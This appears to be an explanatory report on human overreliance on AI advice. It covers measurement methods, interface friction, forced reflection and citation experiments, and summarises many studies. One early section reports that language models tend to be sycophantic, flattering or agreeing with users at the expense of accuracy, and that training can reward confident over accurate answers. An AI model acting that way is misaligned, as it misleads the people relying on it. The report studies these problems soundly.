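# Interface design and model training as ways to reduce overreliance on AI

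## What is overreliance on AI, and at which points can it be reduced?

People overrely on AI when they accept an output that is wrong or hand over a decision that the AI should not make. Examples include a doctor who adopts a mistaken AI diagnosis and a programmer who accepts AI-suggested code with a security hole. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of lawyers whose court brief cited six cases that a language model had made up.

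The opposite of overreliance is underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring AI output that would have helped. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called these two errors in the use of automation misuse (overreliance) and disuse (underreliance). Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it helps and one's own judgment when it does not. Any remedy for overreliance must therefore also be judged by its effect on underreliance, because a warning that scares people away from an AI system altogether will stop them from accepting its errors but also from getting its help.

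Remedies for overreliance can change either the product's interface or the model's training. An interface change alters what surrounds the model's answer, or the steps a user takes, without changing the model. Training changes the model's behaviour through the data or rewards it learns from. Often a developer trains the model and a separate deployer builds or runs the product that uses it, though sometimes one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

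### Reliance, trust and dependence

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as a user's observable action. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose. A person can distrust a bank adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation. Trust makes reliance more likely, but so do a heavy workload and a wish to save time.

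In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) give an example of reliance on AI that did not detectably vary with trust in it. They asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly sorted the patients by how sensitive they were to the drug. The labels were uninformative, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, and the physicians saw each outcome as they went along. They nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and to 56% of the rest. Physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability made no detectable difference to this pattern. This null result comes from a short self-report, and Vinas and colleagues grant that deferring to a classification can be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing else about the disease. Still, it is a reason not to treat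 a trust questionnaire as a measure of reliance.

Dependence is a lasting habit of letting AI replace one's own judgment or skill, and it can develop even when the AI's answers are right. A student who has a chatbot write every essay may lose the ability to write one unaided, even if the essays contain no false statements. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a failure on a particular occasion and dependence as a pattern over time; either can contribute to the other or occur alone. According to *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), researchers often use "dependency", "overuse", "overreliance" and "addiction" interchangeably. The differences matter when comparing results, because a product change that reduces hours of use may not reduce the number of errors people accept.

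### Why chatbot answers invite overreliance

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce true and false statements in the same fluent prose, so users cannot tell them apart by style. Ibrahim and colleagues describe several other features that make this problem worse. Citations, tidy structure and assertive phrasing make answers resemble an expert's work, and expressions of empathy make the system seem more competent than it is. Models also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, and a user who hears their own belief repeated has little reason to check it.

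Overreliance comes partly from how models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Raters often prefer an answer that sounds confident whether or not it is correct, so this method can reward certainty over accuracy. Users also have limited time and attention, and accepting an answer takes less effort than checking it.

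Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, tested how well people spot bad medical advice. They showed 115 participants fifteen short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Five contained wrong advice. Between 11% and 36% of participants judged each of these five accurate, and the share was highest for the headache. Participants generally found the chatbot confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. The figures are rough, since Denecke and Gabarron labelled the advice right or wrong themselves without a clinician's check, and participants only reported what they would do.

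Wrong answers to medical questions are also fairly common. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic".

### Model, system and user

Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes of overreliance and its possible remedies into three levels. One is the system level, meaning the product around the model, so a change at that level is an interface change.

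| Level | What influences overreliance | Remedies they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Human-like language, sycophancy, expressions of certainty | Training that conveys doubt accurately and stops rewarding unwarranted certainty |
| System | Explanations, interface design, frictions | Statements of the model's limits, an extra click, fewer cues that imitate a person |
| User | Limited attention, experience, cognitive biases | Teaching people how the systems fail, and plain summaries of how well they perform |

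Friction is a deliberate delay, limit or extra step in using an AI system. A cognitive forcing function is friction that makes the user think before accepting an output, for instance by requiring the user to answer first. Both are interface changes. Abstention means that a model declines to answer when it lacks the necessary knowledge, and developers can train for it. Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty should be correct. Training can improve calibration, but an interface may be needed to show users the confidence level.

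### The path of one wrong answer

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, read there that bromide can replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

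The problem with such an answer can begin in training. Bromide does replace chloride in some chemical uses, so saying so may be accurate in a chemistry text but dangerous as advice about food. The developer could have prevented the answer at this stage by training the model to ask what the replacement was for, to abstain, or to state plainly that people should not eat bromide.

After the model produces the sentence, the deployer decides how it reaches the reader. The product could have placed a source next to the claim, so that a reader might notice that the claim was about something other than food. It could have recognised a question about diet and added a warning, or withheld the answer until the man had written down what he already knew about bromide. These steps don't require a different model. They don't correct the sentence, but they give the reader a better chance of noticing that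 it is wrong.

The user is the next point at which overreliance can be reduced. The man had studied nutrition at college, which may have made him readier to experiment on himself. He had three months in which he could have looked up sodium bromide or asked a pharmacist. Users also influence the advice they get through how they word their questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and concluded that people do better with online searches or their own judgment than with a chatbot. The models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, but a summary by Nature Asia (2026) describes a weakness that a better model would not remove by itself. In 30 conversations that the researchers read, participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information.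 The models sometimes gave misleading information too.

No employer was involved in this man's decision about salt. But if a dietitian at a clinic had asked a chatbot the same question for a patient, the clinic could have required a second person to approve any unusual substitution, chosen a product built for medical use, or left enough time between appointments for the dietitian to check the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues don't treat employers as a separate level, but they note that skilled professionals accept plausible errors when they lack time, and that an organisation that treats an AI system as an authority signals to its staff that checking is unnecessary.

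In October 2026 Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots. None repeated the bromide error, but Illingworth found omissions in otherwise good answers. Better answers remove some occasions for overreliance, but they also make the remaining faults harder to see, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues expect overreliance to need more measurement as models improve. When an answer leaves out a warning, the reader has no strange claim to look up, as they would with the bromide error.

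### Where the border between model and interface blurs

The words "I'm not sure" can come from the model's training or from the interface, and the user sees the same screen either way. When a developer has trained a model to voice doubt unprompted, the words are trained behaviour, and Ibrahim and colleagues list such phrases among the model-level remedies. They are an interface change if the product adds them to the answer afterwards.

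Some cases fall between interface design and model training. For example, a deployer can send a hidden instruction with the user's question, telling the model to mention its doubts. The model then writes the words itself, but its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) have not changed, so this is an interface change by the definitions above. One can check by asking the model the same question outside the product, without the hidden instruction. If the model still expresses doubt, that behavior comes from training.

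A fixed notice that a product adds to every answer does not show users which answers are likely to be wrong. A model trained to express uncertainty can vary it with the question, and if it is well calibrated, it will express uncertainty more often where it is likely to be wrong. This behavior also carries over to every product built on the model, whereas a deployer can quickly add or remove a fixed notice. An experiment that finds an effect of "I'm not sure" measures how people react to the words, but does not establish whether a real model would produce them at the right times.

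### The two-stage test

Counting how often people follow an AI system does not show whether they rely on it well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. Over three yes-or-no questions, a person who rejects the AI's one wrong answer makes three correct decisions. A person who accepts the wrong answer and rejects a right one makes only one correct decision, despite following the AI just as often.

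Counting separately how often people accept right and wrong advice is better, but someone who ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI may have held it before seeing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance on the assumption that the person has formed their own prediction, and compares what people achieve with the best possible combination of that prediction and the AI's.

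The two-stage test supplies the missing information. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Schemmer and colleagues ran it with hotel reviews, which participants had to sort into genuine and fake. They discard every case in which the first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell from such a case whom the participant relied on. The disagreements that remain are of two kinds. In a helpful disagreement the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. In a harmful disagreement the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. Three measures follow:

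- Relative AI reliance = helpful advice followed ÷ all helpful disagreements
- Relative self-reliance = harmful advice resisted ÷ all harmful disagreements
- Appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance)

Low relative AI reliance indicates underreliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an experiment on interface changes, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) combine the two measures by dividing the share of helpful advice that users followed by the share of harmful advice they followed. At a ratio of 1, users follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, so they show no ability to tell the difference. Above 1, they follow good advice more often than bad, and below 1, they follow bad advice more often.

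Definitions of overreliance differ in how they treat multiple-choice questions where the user and the AI choose different wrong answers, and this affects the calculation. Bo and colleagues count the AI's advice in these cases as harmful, since following it gains nothing. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 let participants decide before seeing the AI's advice. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers, so evidence on professionals is much more limited.

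### An example with 200 disagreements

In an invented example, a company tests a new interface on 100 helpful and 100 harmful disagreements, as Schemmer and colleagues define them. Users follow the advice in 70 of the helpful cases and 60 of the harmful ones with the old interface, and in 55 and 45 with the new one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful advice followed, of 100 | 70 | 55 |
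| Harmful advice followed, of 100 | 60 | 45 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| Correct final choices, of 200 | 110 | 110 |

Overreliance has fallen by a quarter and the ratio has risen, but users make as many correct choices as before. With the old interface, they followed correct advice 70 times and rejected wrong advice 40 times. With the new one, they did each 55 times. They have become more reluctant to follow any advice, and for each error they now avoid, they reject one more piece of correct advice.

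The ratio rises even though users make no more correct choices. With 100 cases of each kind, the number of correct choices is 100 plus the helpful advice followed minus the harmful advice followed. When those two counts fall from 70 and 60 to 55 and 45, their difference stays at 10, so the number correct stays at 110, but dividing one by the other gives a larger number. Users who followed 11 pieces of helpful advice and one harmful piece would score a ratio of 11 and still make 110 correct choices. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines accuracy with initial disagreement as correct final decisions divided by all decisions that began with a disagreement. Unlike the ratio, this measure stays the same here, at 55%.

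The new interface may or may not be an improvement, depending on how much damage each kind of error does and how often the AI is right. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much damage as missing a right one, as it might with medication, the new interface reduces the weighted damage from 150 to 135. But suppose that 180 of the 200 disagreements were helpful and 20 harmful, and that users followed each kind at the same rates as before. Correct choices would then drop from 134 to 110, because users who are more cautious in general would reject more helpful advice, yet the ratio would still rise from 1.17 to 1.22.

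*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations led people to accept more of the good advice but did not help them catch errors, though a reader who saw only the overall score could easily have thought they did.

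The two-stage test changes what it measures, because asking people to answer before they see the advice is itself a cognitive forcing function. Bo and colleagues chose the design partly for that reason, since they wanted crowd workers to engage with the task and expected artificially high overreliance without it. Vinas and colleagues showed the AI's verdict first, on the grounds that most real systems do. A chatbot user who asks a health question has usually not written down an answer beforehand, and the reply may be partly right or may develop over several turns. A reliance drill doesn't require a first answer. It places known errors in the AI's advice and records whether users notice them. This detects only overreliance, so the drill needs a matching check on whether the same users still accept correct advice.

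## Do delays and forced reflection help people catch AI errors?

Besides asking for a first answer, a cognitive forcing function can make the user wait, answer a question about the AI's reasoning, or work out part of the answer alone. In experiments, people using these designs often accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers. With some designs, they also accept fewer of its right answers. Most of the evidence comes from paid volunteers in sessions of an hour or less.

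### How forced reflection could catch errors

The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses result from biased thinking rather than a lack of knowledge. Hospitals can teach doctors about their biases in advance, or interrupt them as they decide with a checklist, a pause, or an instruction to rule out an alternative. Studies of diagnosis suggest that interruptions work better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied such interruptions to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

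The case for forced reflection draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick judgment by rules of thumb from slow, effortful analysis. People who use an AI system repeatedly seem to form a general opinion of how good it is, then follow that opinion instead of examining each recommendation. Explanations often fail to change this, because users take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. A forcing function stops users from accepting the advice at once and gives them time to form their own view. If the advice conflicts with that view, they have a reason to examine it more closely, but they must still know enough to recognise the error.

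Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, collected 73 friction designs from 24 research papers, on subjects ranging from social media to programming lessons. They sorted most of them into three kinds:

- **Asking the user to contribute:** the user has to supply information, reasoning or a judgment, such as a first answer.
- **Restricting access:** the product delays the model's answer or hides it until the user does something.
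- **Reshaping the output:** the product changes the amount or form of what the model provides, for example by giving questions instead of an answer.

Any of these can slow a user down, but they direct the user's effort to different things. Writing a first answer requires thinking about the problem, but a user waiting for a timer may think about something else.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted, and some right ones lost

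Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

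Two versions of the interface showed the advice immediately with an explanation, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three other versions forced some reflection. In one, participants had to click a button to see the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it. In the third, they made their own choice before seeing the advice and could then revise it. A sixth version had no AI.

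When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice removed the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. With forcing, that fell to 48%, and the share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People without any AI chose correctly 49% of the time, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Forcing had a smaller effect on the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement. Agreement with wrong advice fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly.

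Over all questions, people chose the correct ingredient 56% of the time with immediate advice and 57% with forcing. The gain of 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised the total by almost five points. It rose by only one, which suggests that forcing made people do worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. This calculation is rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted, but it suggests that forcing reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, a tradeoff that a two-stage test can measure directly.

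Bo and colleagues ran such a test with 400 American crowd workers and analysed the results of 397. Each person answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's age matters little here because the researchers prepared the advice beforehand and controlled how often it was wrong, which was half the time for the reasoning questions.

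One group saw the advice unchanged, and three groups saw it with one of these changes:

- **Disclaimer:** a sentence below every answer reminded the user to verify it.
- **Highlighted words:** red or pink marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- **Withheld answer:** the advice gave the argument without its conclusion, so users had to work out which option it supported or do the last step of the calculation.

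When the answer is a number, people can follow advice partly, so Bo and colleagues analysed the counting task with three definitions of reliance: moving any distance towards the AI's estimate, moving more than half the distance, and moving almost the whole distance. The table shows their results. An asterisk marks values that differ significantly from the value for unchanged advice (p < 0.05).

| Task and measure | Unchanged advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Withheld answer |
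|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | | | |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62* | 0.63* |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| **Counting, any movement** | | | | |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.67* |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.43* |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
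| **Counting, more than half** | | | | |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55* |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| **Counting, almost all** | | | | |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30* | 0.34 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.68 | 0.79* | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

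On the reasoning questions, people followed 56% of the harmful advice when it was unchanged, 44% with the disclaimer, 38% with highlighted words and 37% when the answer was withheld. Highlighting and withholding also seem to have made people follow less of the helpful advice (52% and 58%, down from 66%), though these drops were not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly raised the appropriate reliance ratio on these questions, and none of the changes did on the counting task. In the counting task, withholding the answer reduced how often helpful advice had any influence, from 91% to 67%, perhaps because some people didn't think the arithmetic was worth doing.

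The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under right and wrong answers, so it gave no clue which were wrong. The result may also be due to chance. The p-value was 0.04, and Bo and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, which included the twelve comparisons of the ratio in the table. If no change had any effect, twelve independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46% of the time. These twelve overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide, but someone should repeat the experiment before a company relies on the result.

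None of the changes significantly improved people's final answers either. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the reasoning questions right alone and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer every time either they or the AI had it. Resisting bad advice helped so little partly because people's own answers were usually wrong too, so rejecting the AI's wrong answer often meant keeping a different wrong one.

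People also couldn't tell from their confidence how well they were doing. On the reasoning questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

### What should people think about?

During a delay, users decide for themselves what to think about. A product can instead ask them a specific question, which may be more useful for long pieces of work, where the user has no single answer to compare with the AI's. Many AI tools now show a plan before or alongside the work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice that it is flawed.

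Ghosh and colleagues had 214 participants review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps), which the draft repeated. One group picked a step and identified an assumption behind it. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers checked to see whether the person had noticed the error.

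Overreliance was lowest with the assumption questions and highest with the what-if questions. The difference was significant but small (Cramér's V of 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues call the assumption questions the most effective design, but these figures support that claim only in comparison with what-if questions, not with asking no questions.

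An additional analysis in the same paper makes the result harder to interpret. When adjusted for participants' traits and the task, accuracy was 33% with assumption questions, 52% in the control group and 58% with what-if questions, the reverse of the unadjusted order. The difference between tasks also reversed, with people judging the flawed plans less accurately than the other plans in the unadjusted results but more accurately in the adjusted ones. Accidentally counting wrong judgments as right in the statistical model would produce this pattern, but Ghosh and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

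Extra information about the plan may explain the advantage of assumption questions as much as the type of thinking they prompted does. GPT-4o wrote these questions separately for each step and supplied possible assumptions to choose from, whereas the what-if questions came from a fixed template.

Combining the two exercises did not significantly reduce overreliance. People nevertheless rated the combination as more helpful than assumption questions alone (r = 0.17, a small effect) or what-if questions alone (r = 0.10), though they also found it more mentally demanding than assumption questions (r = 0.12). A company choosing by user feedback would probably have picked the combination, even though it worked no better. Ghosh and colleagues write that users considered what-if questions more helpful than assumption questions, but the two ratings did not differ significantly. In separate interviews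 with 12 people, six preferred the assumption questions and four preferred the what-if questions.

Another way to direct people's thinking is to leave out part of the AI's explanation. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested such partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more. Any benefit from making people think harder was therefore smaller than the benefit of the information left out.

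Full explanations may have done better here than in other research because the AI's answers were easier to check. A person can check a proposed path by adding up a few numbers, whereas participants in the meal experiment had to notice that an ingredient in the picture was missing from the AI's list. People may have little need for forced reflection when an explanation makes checking easy.

### What the effort costs, and who benefits

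Chen and Gero built six chatbot designs, two for each of their three kinds of friction. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words, one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. After each text, they rated their workload and how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Ownership ratings averaged 2.00 on a five-point scale with the ordinary chatbot.

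| Kind of friction | Design | Increase in felt ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The user writes a prompt of at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long | 1.92 |
| Contribution | The user drafts an answer before the model replies | 1.04 |
| Restricted access | The user holds down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |
| Restricted access | The reply disappears after 15 seconds and the user has to reveal it again | 1.21 |
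| Reshaped output | The model gives one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Reshaped output | The model replies only with questions | 2.25 |

All six designs increased workload, time and writers' sense of ownership. A text took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot. The 20-word minimum added 3.41 minutes, and the questions-only design added 2.96. For these short texts, writing without AI was faster on average than using any of the six designs, and it raised ownership more (by 2.71).

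The designs had less consistent effects on memory. When participants later tried to reproduce what they had written, they scored 0.38 out of 1 for texts written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for those written alone. Five of the six designs improved this score significantly, but the one that asked for a draft answer first did not. Chen and Gero suggest that once people had written their draft, they could still adopt the model's complete text without reading it carefully. Only the one-sentence and questions-only designs helped people recognise their exact sentences among alternatives.

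Chen and Gero did not measure whether anyone caught an error. Ownership and memory are better measures of dependence than of overreliance, since people can feel that a text is theirs, and remember it well, even when it contains a false claim. Still, their finding about the draft answer suggests a limit to the answer-first method. In a multiple-choice test, a user's first answer can clearly conflict with the AI's, but in writing, the model can work the user's idea into a longer text and add errors that the user can't catch by comparing it with their draft.

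The evidence that people dislike the designs that protect them best, a finding researchers often cite from Buçinca and colleagues, is weaker than it sounds. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5 against 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system often did not differ significantly between forcing and immediate advice. The claim rests mainly on a correlation in which people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. That could happen simply because people who trust an AI are more inclined to follow its mistakes.

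Forcing helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. People who don't enjoy mental effort may therefore benefit from forcing if the decision is simple enough.

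### Friction that responds to trust

A product could spare users some of this effort by adding friction only when they are likely to accept an error. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used people's trust in the AI to decide when to intervene. Laypeople answered 30 science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses from written symptoms. Both groups again answered in two stages and saw the AI's confidence beside its answer. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

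Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. In the study by Vinas and colleagues, by contrast, physicians' reliance on the AI did not detectably vary with their ratings of it. Srinivasan and Thomason asked about trust after every question, just after people had seen whether the AI was right, which may have captured changes that a single questionnaire misses.

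When a user's trust was above 8, one version of the system gave reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23%. Giving such reasons on every question helped less, and with an overconfident AI it left highly trusting users worse off than no intervention. When trust was below 5, another version gave reasons in favour of the AI's answer, which reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%.

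Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays on the science questions. A ten-second pause after the advice appeared reduced overreliance among people with high trust. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not make people with low trust more willing to accept good advice. So a delay gave people time to doubt an answer, but it took an argument to persuade them to accept one. No group had to pause on every question, so the experiment did not test whether pausing only when trust was high worked better than pausing every time.

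The method also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now dated. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Each condition in the experiments had only 20 to 30 people.

This is hard to use in a product, mainly because few people would rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from previous interactions, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with users' actual ratings (0.51), and none of their methods reliably detected very high or low trust. Chatbot users also seldom learn immediately whether an answer was right, so their trust may have little to do with the system's performance. A product could instead occasionally test how much users rely on the AI. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes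 a system built at Harvard that does this with probe questions and intervenes more when reliance is high.

### Will people bypass friction, get used to it or leave?

Some people bypass friction within minutes. One of Chen and Gero's participants met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the model's earlier replies into new prompts. Chen and Gero had built in a check against padding. By contrast, many people who saw assumption questions in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment answered more of them than they had to, though they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus.

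Experiments may also underestimate bypassing because researchers remove careless participants. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. This is a reasonable way to get clean data, but a company can't exclude customers who click without reading, and they may need protection most.

People can develop alarm fatigue, learning to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. Bo and colleagues worry that this could happen with their disclaimer, which each person saw only four times. They expect it to work best for new or occasional users. They suggest varying the wording or showing it only where errors are common, but tested neither idea. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examined the AI's counter-arguments less closely when these appeared every time. This would be consistent with alarm fatigue, but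 they did not measure attention.

The experiments also made errors unusually common. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meal questions, half of the reasoning questions and three of the five writing plans. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who follows an instruction to check every answer will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. As models improve, users have less reason to keep checking, and it becomes more likely that the drawbacks of friction outweigh its benefits.

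The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. He thinks professionals in fields such as medicine and law may be more willing to accept it. This is an expert's opinion without usage data behind it, and the experiments can't test it because their participants were paid to finish and had no rival chatbot to switch to. There is some sign of the problem in Chen and Gero's study, where one participant gave up on the disappearing replies and said, "I just wrote it myself."

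Making friction optional would avoid driving people away. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which takes users through a problem step by step instead of giving the answer. But people who switch on such a mode have already decided to think for themselves, so it may not reach those who overrely most.

None of these experiments shows what happens over weeks of use. The typical session lasted just under ten minutes for Bo and colleagues, about fifteen for Buçinca and colleagues, and about an hour for Ghosh and colleagues and for Chen and Gero. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants answered 30 questions. Chen and Gero call for research on when and why people turn friction on over days or weeks. With more practice, users might learn to click through the extra steps, or they might form a habit of checking that lasts when the interface no longer requires it.

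## Do links to sources lead users to check answers?

A link to a source makes an answer easier to check, but users can ignore it, whereas forced reflection makes every user do extra work. Users who open the page may find that it contradicts the answer, which reduces overreliance. Others may take the link as a sign that the answer is well supported and accept the answer without opening the page, which increases overreliance if the answer is wrong.

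Links can make an answer look credible and also lead users to check it, so measuring average trust can't separate the two effects. Researchers can instead change the links. If links to irrelevant or nonexistent pages raise trust, the presence of links is enough to make an answer look credible. Researchers can also compare right and wrong answers. If links make answers look more credible in general, people should accept more of both, whereas reading accurate pages should make them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Comparing people who open links with people who don't is weaker evidence, because someone who opens a link may already doubt the answer. A stricter test would give some users working links and others the same addresses as plain text that they can't open.

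### Trust in answers with bad links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to 4,927 people, a representative sample of American adults. The results covered nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some people saw the results with references, and others saw them without. Some references were accurate, while others were broken or made up.

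Li and Aral found that references increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, whether or not the references were valid. The effect on trust was significant for only three of the nine questions. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so the links prompted some of them to look further. The study did not measure reliance.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations, and others got random ones from other participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did, and random citations raised it less than relevant ones. People checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had them. When they had checked a random citation,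 they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

The two experiments differ on whether bad links reduce users' trust in an answer. One possible reason is that Ding and colleagues' website displayed a citation's address when the user moved the mouse over it. An address taken from someone else's question would often look out of place, whereas a made-up reference can look exactly right.

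### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance directly. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In 11 cases, participants reached the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. It presented each answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable links, or with both. Participants were allowed to open the links but not to search the web, and nobody told them whether Theta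 was right.

The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's. The last column averages their accuracy over the questions that Theta got right and those it got wrong.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
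| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

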